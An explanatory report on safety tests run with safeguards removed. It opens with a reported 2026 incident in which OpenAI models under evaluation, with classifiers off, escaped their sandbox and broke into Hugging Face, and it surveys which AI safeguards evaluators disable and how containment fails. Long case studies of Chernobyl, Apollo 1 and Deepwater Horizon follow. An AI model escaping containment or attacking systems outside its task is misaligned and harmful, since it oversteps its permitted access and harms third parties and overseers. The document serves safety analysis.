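# How tests that remove safeguards create new hazards, and why the remaining protections can fail

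## Why are safety tests sometimes run with safeguards removed?

Engineers and AI evaluators sometimes run reduced-safeguard tests, in which they deliberately switch off, weaken or leave out one or more normal safeguards to find out what a system does without them. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI ran such a test, ExploitGym, on its own models. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find security holes in software and exploit them. OpenAI had turned off its classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs in its public products. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions away from other systems, separated the tested models from the internet. The models got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

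OpenAI deliberately left the classifiers off to find out the most that its models could do, and other evaluators work in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also disabled classifiers in its hacking tests that month, and its *Incident Report* (2026) calls such choices common practice. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), described those tests as having "reduced safeguards". There are good reasons for the practice, and some apply equally to power stations.

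### Hazards, safeguards and layers

A hazard is a state of a system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as rising pressure in a boiler or a skilled hacking agent with a path to the internet. A safeguard is anything meant to prevent a hazard, stop it from causing harm or limit the harm. Safeguards include devices such as relief valves, people such as the operator who watches the gauge, and rules, margins and trained behaviours. A demand is an event that requires a safeguard to act. A safeguard may go years without a demand, and during that time people learn little about whether it works.

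Hazardous technologies usually have many safeguards. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes, unlike those in real cheese, open, close and move. A hole in one slice rarely matters, but harm can occur when holes in many slices briefly line up. Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It uses several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. The layers need to be independent, because four layers that all fail together protect no better than one, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats this independence as a necessary part of defence in depth in its safety and security glossary.

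Some safeguards prevent a dangerous event, while others limit its effects. The IAEA's five levels for a nuclear plant run from prevention to limitation: prevent departures from normal operation, detect and control those that occur, keep a fault from damaging the reactor core, control a severe accident, and reduce the harm from any radiation that escapes. In an AI test, a classifier that blocks an attack belongs near the start of that sequence, and an engineer who shuts down the run after an alarm belongs near the end. A safeguard's place also depends on which event is being considered. A sandbox only limits the effects of a model's attack, because the model can still attack whatever it can reach. For an outside company that the model might otherwise have reached, the same sandbox prevents the attack, and it may be the last safeguard that does.

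Some safeguards are part of the product being tested, such as a model's training to refuse, its classifiers and its standing instructions. Others are part of the test's containment, which means all the barriers between the test and the outside world, including the sandbox, the block on outgoing traffic and the separate hardware. Switching off a classifier leaves the containment in place but may change what it has to stop. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that testing without the product's safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Where the existing barriers are too weak for that, testers need a compensating measure, a temporary protection that replaces the one they removed.

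### What the removal is for

A working safeguard hides the capabilities and protections beneath it, so testers have to remove it to see them. If a well-guarded model declines to write malware, the refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have written it. Similarly, when a plant runs for years without an accident, its managers cannot tell from the record which layer of protection was responsible. Reason quotes the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who calls reliability "a dynamic non-event" because people and machines keep making adjustments that few notice when nothing happens.

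The clearest reason to remove a safeguard is to test the backup behind it. The IAEA counts equipment as failed once it cannot do its job, whether or not it is needed at the time, and notes that a backup's failure may not show until somebody tests it or the system in front of it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant needs its safeguards 100 times a year, that the primary fails one time in 1,000, and that the backup, unknown to anyone, fails one time in ten. The backup is then needed about once in ten years and fails about once in a century. (This assumes that the backup does no worse on the cases the primary misses, which may be generous.) With the primary switched off, the backup is needed all 100 times and fails about ten times a year, so the engineers learn of the weakness within weeks. But unless another layer of protection catches those ten failures, each of them can end in an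 accident.

For AI models, the usual aim is to find an upper bound on ability. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, as distinct from what it does in ordinary use. One success proves that the model can do a task, but a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt, another tool or a longer run might have worked. Far more people will also attempt the task after release than before it. Evaluators compensate by giving themselves advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a model without its safeguards.

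Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques, including better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers, improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computation used for training. An evaluator who skips these techniques, or leaves in place a filter that limits their effect, may report that a model is harmless when a determined user could show otherwise.

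European policy also encourages testing without safeguards. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) sets out how companies that sign it should assess severe risks. Its definition of a "model" includes the most advanced versions with limited or no safety mitigations, so a company cannot assess only the safeguarded product it sells. Signatories must also use elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). How many safeguards must be removed at once to meet these requirements is a separate question.

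A low score from a model tested without safeguards is very useful to its developer. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that these limitations had given it confidence in deploying them. If a model cannot do something without safeguards, it presumably cannot do it with them either, so the developer does not have to rely on the safeguards. But this reasoning works only for weak models, and fifteen months later OpenAI's models were inside Hugging Face's systems. With a strong model, the test shows the developer how good the safeguards need to be, but running it is no longer harmless. Earlier models were too weak to do much damage during a test, but nobody had designed that weakness as a safeguard, and nobody would be told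 when it was gone.

Finally, attackers may remove the safeguards themselves. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with the skill and computing power can train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI prepared for this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss (trained it further for a narrow purpose) to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with the original model. Testing only the version with safeguards would have revealed little about what a hostile user could turn the model into.

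The argument for removing safeguards in tests is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because an outsider can't switch off the classifier and has to trick it or steal the weights. Both are plausible, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists the adversarial removal of guardrails and the theft of models among the sources of risk that companies should consider. An evaluator who thinks theft is unlikely has less reason to test for it, but the upper bound from such a test still helps in deciding how well to guard the weights.

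### What AI evaluators switch off

Classifiers are the safeguard most often removed. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all ran without them in the tests that went wrong in 2026, and Anthropic also left out its usual monitoring for misuse. Removing classifiers lets testers see what the underlying model would produce. OpenAI later found that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk outputs in ExploitGym as unsafe, which suggests that a run with blocking switched on would have measured the classifiers and revealed little about the model. Outside evaluators need the developer's consent to test without classifiers, which AISI has as a trusted testing partner but members of the public do not.

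Refusal training is part of the model itself, so developers can't switch it off. Instead, they make a "helpful-only" version, which carries out requests that the ordinary version would decline. This lets evaluators check whether a model is unable to do a task or is just refusing. Anthropic sometimes tests helpful-only models, but the models in its 2026 incidents had kept their safety training. Because "without safeguards" can describe different kinds of tests, readers need to know which safeguards were missing before drawing conclusions from the result.

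Production system prompts are the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI gives its research models lighter, generic prompts, which lets it observe how a model behaves when nobody has spelled out the limits. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the Codex prompt and the software Codex wraps around the model could together cut the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than one per cent of its former level. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from this figure how much the prompt did alone.

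Action review checks an agent's steps one at a time. In one Codex mode, a second model reviews commands that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI's tests did not use this review. Without interruptions, an agent can follow a long chain of steps to its end, so evaluators can see how far it gets unaided.

Limits on computation also act as a safeguard, because capping how long a model can work limits the harm it can do. OpenAI gave its agents a range of budgets for reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in which a model works through a problem, and some were far larger than those of its products. Future of Life Institute also notes flexible token limits in reported cyber evaluations and, in evaluations concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, scores that count a task as solved if any of five attempts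 succeeds. Larger budgets and repeated attempts show what a patient attacker with money could obtain. AISI similarly notes that malicious actors differ widely in the computing resources available to them.

Unlike the other safeguards on the list, network limits are part of the containment. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. OpenAI gave the agents in ExploitGym no direct internet access, only a controlled supply of software packages, and Anthropic believed that its test environments were closed. Closing the network makes a test somewhat less realistic, since real attackers look things up and fetch tools, but leaving it open means that a mistake by the model, or by the people who wrote the task, can affect a stranger's computer.

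### Flaws that another safeguard hides

When testers remove a safeguard, they may find that another protection never worked properly, or worked only because of the one they removed. This report calls such a defect a "second-order design flaw", meaning a flaw in a protection, or in how protections depend on each other, that stays hidden while another safeguard works. For example, a sandbox might contain a package server with a vulnerability that gives access to the internet. The sandbox looks secure as long as a classifier blocks every attempt to attack the server. "Second-order design flaw" is a working label, not an established technical term, but it overlaps with two established terms.

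The closer term is "latent condition", which Reason uses for a weakness that goes unnoticed in a system until other events expose it. He contrasts latent conditions with active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Designers, builders, managers and procedure writers create latent conditions, and even a sound decision can introduce one. Latent conditions can lie dormant for years, but unlike most active failures, they can be found before anything goes wrong. Every second-order design flaw is a latent condition, but Reason's term is broader. It also covers understaffing, fatigue and time pressure, and it does not require that another safeguard hide the weakness.

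A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more protections from one shared cause. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the tsunami at Fukushima was such a cause and overwhelmed defences that engineers had designed with single failures in mind. A second-order design flaw is a standing defect that may make such an event possible. If two backup pumps draw power through the same low-lying cable, the defect exists before any flood, and a flood that disables the cable causes a common-cause failure. Some second-order design flaws involve no shared cause. For example, a single backup pump may be too small for its job, and the flaw can go unnoticed as long as the main pump keeps running and nobody checks the backup.

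One of the better arguments for running a reduced-safeguard test is that it can reveal such flaws, but it may reveal them by causing an accident. How does removing a safeguard create dangers that normal operation does not have, and why do the remaining protections that testers rely on sometimes fail?

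## What went wrong in the Chernobyl turbine test?

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was destroyed on 26 April 1986 during a test meant to check a safeguard. The operators had blocked some safety systems, but IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group that wrote it, concluded that this made little difference. It mattered far more that the operators had used up a margin whose importance nobody had explained to them, and that the emergency shutdown system, which they had left switched on, had a flaw that could make it raise the power before lowering it. The popular story that reckless operators switched off one safety system after another until nothing could stop the reactor goes back to the account Soviet officials gave in Vienna four months after the accident, and much of that account has not held up.

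### What the test was for, and who had checked it

A reactor needs cooling water even after it shuts down, and the pumps that supply the water need electricity. If Chernobyl lost outside power, diesel generators would take over, but they needed time to start. The designers planned to power some of the pumps from the turbine's generator until the diesels were running, since a heavy turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops. The design relied on this in the worst accident it provided for, in which a large pipe burst and the plant lost its connection to the grid.

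Engineers should have tested whether unit 4's turbine generator could supply adequate power while slowing down before the unit entered service in December 1983, but they did not, according to a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg. The IAEA printed the report as an annex to INSAG-7. A 1982 trial on unit 3 had already shown that the slowing generator could not supply adequate power for long enough. Engineers tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985, and the plant scheduled the next attempt for April 1986, when unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance.

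The test programme required operators to disconnect the emergency core cooling system, which injects water after a pipe bursts, so that it would not interfere with the test. The 1984 and 1985 programmes had required the same. The test was therefore meant to run with reduced safeguards, though the planned reduction was modest.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, drew up the programme, and the chief engineer authorised the disconnection. Soviet rules did not require the plant to get approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator, but Shteynberg's commission thought the plant should have done so because the test changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with protection systems. People at the plant had regarded the test as mainly electrical, and the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* blames poor coordination between the test team and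 the staff responsible for the reactor's safety.

Critics also pointed out that the programme's section on safety measures was blank. Dyatlov replied in Nuclear Engineering International in 1991 that the measures appeared elsewhere in the document, as preparatory work. The commission found the safety measures not entirely satisfactory, but thought that the programme and the plant's other instructions together gave a sufficient basis for a safe test. It thought the real problem was that the people who wrote the programme did not know how the reactor would behave under the planned conditions.

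The IAEA advisers were confident that independent analysis of the design would have exposed its defects. Exposing them may not have been enough, because the designers already knew about the worst one and had not corrected it. But a reviewer who told the plant's staff about that defect could have changed the outcome.

### Why the reactor was dangerous at low power

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium nuclei release neutrons that split more nuclei. Reactivity measures whether the reaction is growing or shrinking. *The Accident and the Safety of RBMK-Reactors* (1996), by GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, defines it as ρ = (k − 1)/k, where k is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before. Power is steady when reactivity is zero and rises when it is positive.

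How fast the power rises depends on the 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of neutrons that appear late, when the products of earlier fissions decay. This share is written β. While reactivity stays below β, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so the power climbs slowly enough for people and machines to control. Above β, the reaction can grow without them, and unless some other effect checks it, the power multiplies within milliseconds, too fast for any control rod to stop.

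Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. Blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons so that they would split uranium more readily, while water flowed through tubes past the fuel, boiled and carried away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer, so more steam increased reactivity and power, which produced still more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and this property a positive void coefficient. In a core with well-used fuel, like that of unit 4, turning all the water to steam would have added about 5β of reactivity. But the designers had calculated that a complete loss of water would make the reactor shut itself down.

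Extra steam tended to raise the reactor's power, while hotter fuel tended to lower it by absorbing more neutrons. Near full power, the fuel effect was stronger. At low power, the steam effect could be stronger because a given rise in power produced a much larger volume of extra steam, as Dyatlov explained in Nuclear Engineering International. The plant's staff had measured the combined effect only near full power, where it was negative and so counteracted a rise in power. Shteynberg's commission found no calculations or measurements for anything below half power.

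Low power also brought xenon poisoning. One product of fission, iodine-135, decays with a half-life of about seven hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon as fast as it forms. When the power drops, fewer neutrons destroy it, but the iodine already in the core keeps producing it. The xenon builds up for hours, and operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reaction going.

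The operating reactivity margin expressed how much control-rod absorption was still in the core, counted in standard rods. Below 26 rods the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down the reactor. They understood these limits as a way to control the distribution of power, because a core 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across needed enough rods in it to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that a low margin also strengthened the void effect and weakened the emergency shutdown. To check the margin, they had to wait for a computer about 50 metres from the control desk to calculate it, which took 10 to 15 minutes according to the IAEA and about five according to Dyatlov.

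The flaw in the shutdown system was in the design of the control rods. Most rods had a 4.5-metre length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator raised the absorber, the graphite took its place and kept out water, so that moving the rod had a greater effect. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so a fully raised rod left 1.25 metres of water above the displacer and 1.25 metres below it. When the rod came down, the absorber entered at the top, but at the bottom the graphite pushed out water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite. This increased reactivity in the lower part of the core. Engineers call this the positive scram effect ("scram" means an emergency shutdown).

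The rods were also slow, moving at 0.4 metres a second and taking 18 seconds to insert fully, so the graphite needed about three seconds to clear the water beneath it. Only rods that started at or near the top caused the problem, and a low margin meant that nearly all of them were there. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of about 30 rods, a shutdown quickly introduced strong negative reactivity. With 15, it introduced less than β of negative reactivity in the first six seconds. With seven, the net effect was positive for the first eight seconds, so the shutdown initially sped up the reaction.

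### The night of 25–26 April

The operators began reducing power at 01:06 on 25 April and had reached 1,600 megawatts of heat, half of full power, by 03:47. Xenon built up, and at 07:10 the computer recorded a margin of 13.2 rods, below the limit of 15. But the computer had left out 12 automatic rods, and Dyatlov argued that the true figure never fell below the limit. At 14:00 the operators disconnected the emergency core cooling system. The grid controller in Kiev then asked for a delay because the grid needed the electricity, and the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours without its emergency cooling.

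The operators resumed reducing power at 23:10, with a margin of 26 rods. A new shift came on at midnight, and by 00:05 the reactor was at 720 MW, close to the 700 MW that Dyatlov's programme specified. The power kept falling, and at 00:28, at about 500 MW, the operators switched from one automatic control system to another. The power then collapsed to about 30 MW. The 1986 account attributed the collapse to an operator's error, but later investigators could not establish the cause.

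As xenon accumulated, the operators withdrew more rods to bring the power back up. By about 01:00 they had steadied it at 200 MW, roughly 6 per cent of full power, and Dyatlov decided to run the test at that level. At 01:03 and 01:07 they started the last two of the eight main pumps, as the programme required. The extra flow reduced the steam in the core and therefore the reactivity, and according to the World Nuclear Association the operators had to withdraw still more rods to compensate. A magnetic tape recorded the reactor's condition at 01:22:30. Specialists at the Smolensk plant used it to calculate that the margin had been about eight rods, but they did so only after the accident, so nobody in the control room had that figure during the test.

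At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine and the test began. As the generator slowed, so did the four pumps it powered. For the next 36 seconds, according to Shteynberg's commission, the instruments showed nothing that required action. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, AZ-5. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast, and it had already passed 530 MW.

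By then, because of xenon in the middle of the core, the upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. In the commission's reconstruction, the descending rods set off a surge in the lower half that broke up some of the fuel. The hot fuel flashed water to steam, fuel channels burst, and the void effect spread the surge through the rest of the core. The core's enclosure could withstand the steam from only about two burst channels. When more failed, the pressure shifted the structure above the core and jammed the rods about halfway down. The control engineer noted "severe shocks" in the log entry for 01:24, and witnesses reported two explosions a few seconds apart.

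### Which lost protections mattered

In 1986 the Soviet delegation blamed the accident on "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. INSAG's first report, INSAG-1, relied on the delegation's evidence and listed three protections that the operators had disabled. When INSAG reviewed that list for a later report, INSAG-7, it upheld little of it.

Disconnecting the emergency core cooling system did not affect how the accident began or developed. No signal to start the system came before the explosion, and afterwards, as Dyatlov said, there was effectively no reactor left to cool. The World Nuclear Association says the system might have reduced the impact slightly. The IAEA group accepted that the chief engineer could authorise the disconnection, although Shteynberg's commission thought it broke another operating rule. Both considered it irrelevant to the cause, but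 the IAEA group criticised running the plant for so long without a vital safety system as a sign of poor attitudes to safety.

The operators had blocked a trip, or automatic shutdown, designed to stop the reactor when the second of its two turbines stopped. The rules required them to block it at such low power. The trip worked by dropping the same flawed rods, so if it had been active, it would have dropped them at 01:23:04, and the reactor would probably have exploded 36 seconds sooner. This conclusion was the biggest reversal from INSAG-1, which had claimed that "this trip would have saved the reactor".

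The third trip responded to low water in the steam drums, which separate steam from water. The operators broke a rule by not raising its setting for the conditions that night, but the trip worked at the lower setting. The World Nuclear Association still reports that they deactivated the steam-drum trips at around 01:19, but the IAEA group found that they had not, and that doing so would not have affected the accident.

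Running the reactor continuously below 700 MW was not banned, although INSAG-1 had also reported that it was, based on remarks by Soviet experts in Vienna. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that he had put 700 MW in the programme because he expected to check some safety valves before the turbine test, and they needed a lot of steam. He accepted 200 MW because it was enough for the turbine test.

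The low power made the reactor more dangerous, whether or not the rules allowed it. Shteynberg's commission thought that the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, though nobody had checked this by calculation. Dyatlov insisted that the reactor had no safe power level. The IAEA advisers most harshly criticized the decision to change the test on the spot, with the plant in a very different condition from the one planned. This criticism seems fair even if every step was permitted, because the collapse in power gave the staff good reason to stop and ask what else had changed.

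The reactivity margin is the one lost protection that clearly contributed. The operators broke the 15-rod rule, and even Dyatlov, who defended them on almost everything else, admitted that they had overlooked it. The IAEA group thought the low margin had greatly strengthened the void effect. Dyatlov countered in Nuclear Engineering International that the seven missing rods had added 0.14 percentage points of reactivity to a void effect that already stood at 2.5 to 3 per cent. If he is right, the margin mattered mainly through the shutdown system, because the drop from 15 rods to about eight could make that system increase reactivity instead of weakly reducing it.

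Even so, following the rule would not have made the reactor safe. Shteynberg's commission described how the reactor could have reached a similar state without anyone making a mistake. If the automatic controls had cut the reactor from full power to 200–300 MW with a margin of 26 rods, xenon could have reduced the margin to below 15 rods in about an hour, and any attempt to shut down might then have caused the same accident. Dyatlov also recalled that operators had sometimes seen high-power alarms just after earlier emergency shutdowns, but had dismissed them as false because they could not explain them.

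### A flaw found in 1983 and left in place

Specialists had discovered the positive scram effect in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and, according to Shteynberg's commission, at Chernobyl 4. That December the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power could add reactivity. It thought closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

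The chief design engineer's organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 out of 211 and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody put this limit into the operating instructions. The commission doubted that the limit would have been enough, since it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. Redesigning the rods would have removed the fault. Dyatlov wrote that a new design was ready in December 1984, but the plants did not receive it before the accident.

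The IAEA group attributed the inaction to a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. Almost exactly those conditions occurred in April 1986. The defect in the shutdown system stayed hidden as long as there was a sufficient margin of partly inserted rods, but the people who had to maintain that margin did not know that the shutdown depended on it.

Within six weeks of the accident, Soviet authorities announced the main remedies, including a minimum margin of 30 control rods and a limit on how far operators could raise the rods. Engineers later replaced the rods with an improved design, cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate set of 24 fast rods that act within 2.5 seconds.

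### What is still in dispute

The Soviet delegation did not mention the rod flaw in Vienna in 1986. Some Western analysts struggled to reproduce the surge from the void effect alone and looked for another mechanism, and Soviet experts acknowledged the positive scram effect in 1987. Inside the Soviet Union, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute had already blamed the design of the core and the rods in a letter to the institute's director on 1 May 1986, five days after the accident. At two meetings that June, an official scientific council nevertheless blamed the accident entirely on the staff.

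INSAG-7 shifted most of the emphasis to the design and to weak safety practices across the Soviet nuclear industry, but it still called critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". Dyatlov rejected both INSAG reports. He argued that the design was the sole cause and that INSAG-7 still found ways to blame people for failing to compensate for defects they had not known about. He was hardly neutral, since he had written the test programme, decided to run it at 200 MW and gone to prison for his part in the accident. But Shteynberg's commission, which had no such stake, agreed with him that the blocked trips had not caused the accident and that the pumps had kept working until the surge. His claim that the design was the only cause is harder to accept, because the commission also found that the operators had made the surge worse by withdrawing too many rods.

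Dyatlov also argued that the turbine test had no bearing on the accident, since cancelling it and pressing the emergency shutdown button would have ended the same way. The commission's findings partly support this. It thought that from about 00:30 the operators probably could not have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. Cancelling the test may therefore have made no difference by the time the turbine began to slow, but the preparations for the test had helped to put the reactor in that state.

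Investigators also disagree about what started the surge. Shteynberg's commission and Dyatlov argued that pressing the shutdown button started it. The power had not risen while the turbine slowed, and when the Kurchatov Institute compared 13 scenarios with the recorded data, only the one based on the displacers fitted. The institute that had designed the reactor disagreed. In calculations published in 1990, it confirmed that the rods had caused local surges but found them too small to damage the fuel, so it looked for an additional cause, such as failing pumps or steam entering the core. The designers had an obvious interest in finding another cause, and the commission doubted their methods. But no model of the accident was very reliable. In one, a 20 per cent change in the assumed starting distribution of power altered the number of fuel assemblies reaching the point of destruction from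 five to 40.

No one has established why the operator pressed the button. According to the 1986 account, he might have seen the power rising. The commission found no such rise and could not explain his action. Dyatlov, who stood about ten metres away, said that the control room was quiet and that the staff were shutting down the reactor because the work was finished, as they had agreed beforehand. The IAEA group declined to choose between the explanations of the surge. It argued that the choice did not affect its verdict on the design, because the rods could have caused the accident whether or not they did.

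## How can a test create a hazard that normal operation does not have?

A test creates a hazard when it brings about a dangerous state that would not otherwise have existed, rather than only revealing a danger that was already there. For example, a relief valve that has rusted shut is faulty whether or not anyone tests the boiler. But if a tester raises the pressure to see whether the valve opens, the high pressure exists only because of the test. If the boiler then bursts, the explosion required both the fault that the test revealed and the pressure that it created.

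Most accidents during tests are mixed in this way. The part that comes from the test itself can arise by at least five routes.

### Five routes to a new hazard

A test may put a system into a state in which nobody has checked the other protections. Engineers check protections under the conditions they expect in use, but testers need different conditions, so they change the power, the pressure or the order of operations. A protection may then respond weakly, too late or in the wrong direction, and nobody finds out until it is needed. The Chernobyl operators brought their reactor into a state in which the emergency shutdown could raise the power. Protections can fail in these ways even if every safety device stays switched on, so a list of disabled devices is a poor guide to a test's risk.

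Sometimes a safeguard has a second function that nobody recorded. Testers judge whether they need the safeguard by its official purpose. If that purpose does not apply during the test, they switch the safeguard off and lose the unrecorded function too. Suppose a company installs a classifier to stop customers from using its model to write malware. The company's evaluators do not intend to write malware, so removing the classifier looks harmless. But the classifier might also have blocked an attack that the model started without being asked, and there may be no other safeguard that would.

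Some tests create hazards by adding energy, pressure or incentive beyond what normal operation involves. Engineers may test a vessel for leaks by pressurizing it beyond its usual level, which can split a weak seam that would otherwise have lasted for years. Similarly, an AI evaluation that scores a capable agent on breaking into software steers it towards attacks that few ordinary users would request. If the evaluators also remove safeguards, fewer protections remain to stop these additional attacks.

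Testers can also wrongly conclude that a test is isolated after closing the connections they know about. If they have missed a connection, or misjudged one that the test needs, such as ExploitGym's supply of software packages, the effects of the test can escape through it. A missed connection may do no harm for years in normal operation, because nothing in the system is looking for a way out.

Finally, people relax because it is "only a test". They skip a signature or leave the rescue team at its station, and an accident that others could have contained gets worse. They may also fail to restore what they disabled. If a technician closes a valve for a test and forgets to reopen it, the system goes back into service without that protection, and the harm may come months later.

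### Apollo 1: a fire in a "non-hazardous" test

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee climbed into their Apollo spacecraft at Kennedy Space Center in Florida to rehearse a launch. The rocket beneath them had no fuel. Engineers called the rehearsal the "plugs-out" test because they would disconnect the spacecraft from its ground cables during a simulated flight and check that everything still worked.

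According to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (1967), the agency routinely classified tests as hazardous only if they involved fuelled vehicles, propellants that ignite on contact, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosive devices or an altitude chamber. The plugs-out test involved none of these, so NASA did not classify it as hazardous.

The Apollo 204 cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), slightly above the 14.7 psi of ordinary air at sea level. Air is only about a fifth oxygen, so the cabin had more than five times the usual amount. It also contained nylon netting, Velcro and other material that could burn. After the accident, NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the test conditions "extremely hazardous". Neither NASA nor its contractor had recognised this beforehand, according to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*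 (1968), an extract from a Senate report.

The test's classification affected how much protection the crew got. A flow chart from the Apollo 204 Review Board (1967) shows a safety review of each test procedure to identify hazards, followed by formal approval for hazardous operations. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch facilities, reports that the space center did not apply its usual procedures for hazardous tests, because NASA had not considered this one hazardous. No fire, rescue or medical teams stood by, and nobody had written a procedure for a fire inside the cabin.

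The rocket's fuel would have been a serious hazard, but its presence would also have triggered those precautions, which NASA left out along with the fuel. At the crew's request, the organisers added an emergency escape drill to the end of the plugs-out test rather than hold it during a later countdown rehearsal, which would use a fully fuelled rocket and which NASA had identified as hazardous.

The spacecraft's earlier tests in an altitude chamber make the classification look even stranger. Engineers had filled the same cabin with pure oxygen above 14.7 psi four times, for a total of 6 hours and 15 minutes, more than twice as long as on the day of the fire. NASA routinely classified chamber tests as hazardous, but it did not classify the launch pad test that way, even though that test also used pure oxygen. The earlier hours in the chamber without a fire may also have reassured people, though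 that is a guess.

Other precautions had lapsed too. The staff received 209 pages of revised procedures at 5:30 on the evening before the test and four more at 10:00 the next morning, two hours into the test. They also went ahead on an oral agreement, without completing and signing the list of conditions required before the test. NASA's review board did not think the revisions contributed to the accident, but their late arrival left the staff little time to learn the changes.

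Technicians fitted the hatches and began filling the cabin with oxygen at 2:45 p.m. Radio trouble delayed the countdown, and at 6:20 it was still stopped at ten minutes before launch. At 6:30:55 the power failed briefly, probably because a damaged wire had sparked. Ten seconds later the crew reported a fire. At about 6:31:19 the pressure reached at least 29 psi and burst the cabin, and by about 6:31:30 the atmosphere inside was lethal.

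The astronauts could not get out, because the rising pressure held the inner hatch shut. A valve could vent the cabin, but the board estimated that opening it would have delayed the rupture by less than a second. Workers outside fled when the cabin burst, then came back and worked largely by touch in the smoke. Some had no working mask, and the working masks were meant for toxic fumes, not dense smoke. They got the last of the three hatches open about five minutes after the first report of fire, and the firefighters arrived a few minutes later.

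The wiring shows how a protection can work less well when conditions change. In pure oxygen at 5 psi, roughly the cabin pressure in space, wires with Teflon insulation could melt completely without starting a sustained fire. At 16.5 psi, sparks could ignite material several inches away. The experiments are not directly comparable, because one involved overheated wires and the other sparks, but they show that good results at the lower pressure did not establish how safe the wiring was on the launch pad. The Teflon also wore through easily, and circuit breakers could not act fast enough to prevent a spark.

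The board named six conditions that led to the disaster. Five came with the spacecraft:

- a sealed cabin pressurised with oxygen
- combustible material throughout the cabin
- vulnerable wiring
- vulnerable pipes carrying a combustible, corrosive coolant
- inadequate means of escape

The test revealed these conditions but did not create them. The rehearsal copied a launch, so the crew would have faced much the same cabin on launch day, including the high-pressure oxygen.

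The sixth condition, inadequate provision for rescue and medical help, arose partly from the test, since a fuelled rocket would have brought extra precautions. It is hard to say whether they would have saved anyone. The board estimated that the astronauts lost consciousness within 15 to 30 seconds of the first spacesuit failing and that nobody could have revived them after another four minutes. The workers had no suitable masks or plan, and they opened the last hatch roughly a minute too late. A prepared team might have been quicker, but the crew would also have had to survive the fire.

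### Deepwater Horizon: a failed test that the crew passed

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave Macondo, a well in the Gulf of Mexico whose top lay on the sea floor about a mile below. The oil company BP was in charge of the well, and the contractor Transocean supplied the rig and its drilling crew. BP needed to seal the well until another rig came to prepare it for production.

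Cement and drilling mud were meant to keep oil and gas out of the well. Engineers had pumped cement into the bottom to block the way in, and the well was full of mud, a heavy fluid whose weight pushed back against the pressure of the reservoir. To leave the well, the crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater and rely on the cement, so they needed to find out whether the cement would hold.

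That morning the crew had pumped fluid into the well to 2,700 psi and held it there for 30 minutes without a leak. This test showed that the upper part of the well could keep fluid in, but it did not reach the cement at the bottom. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling explains that only a negative-pressure test could check the cement. In such a test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside and watches whether anything flows in.

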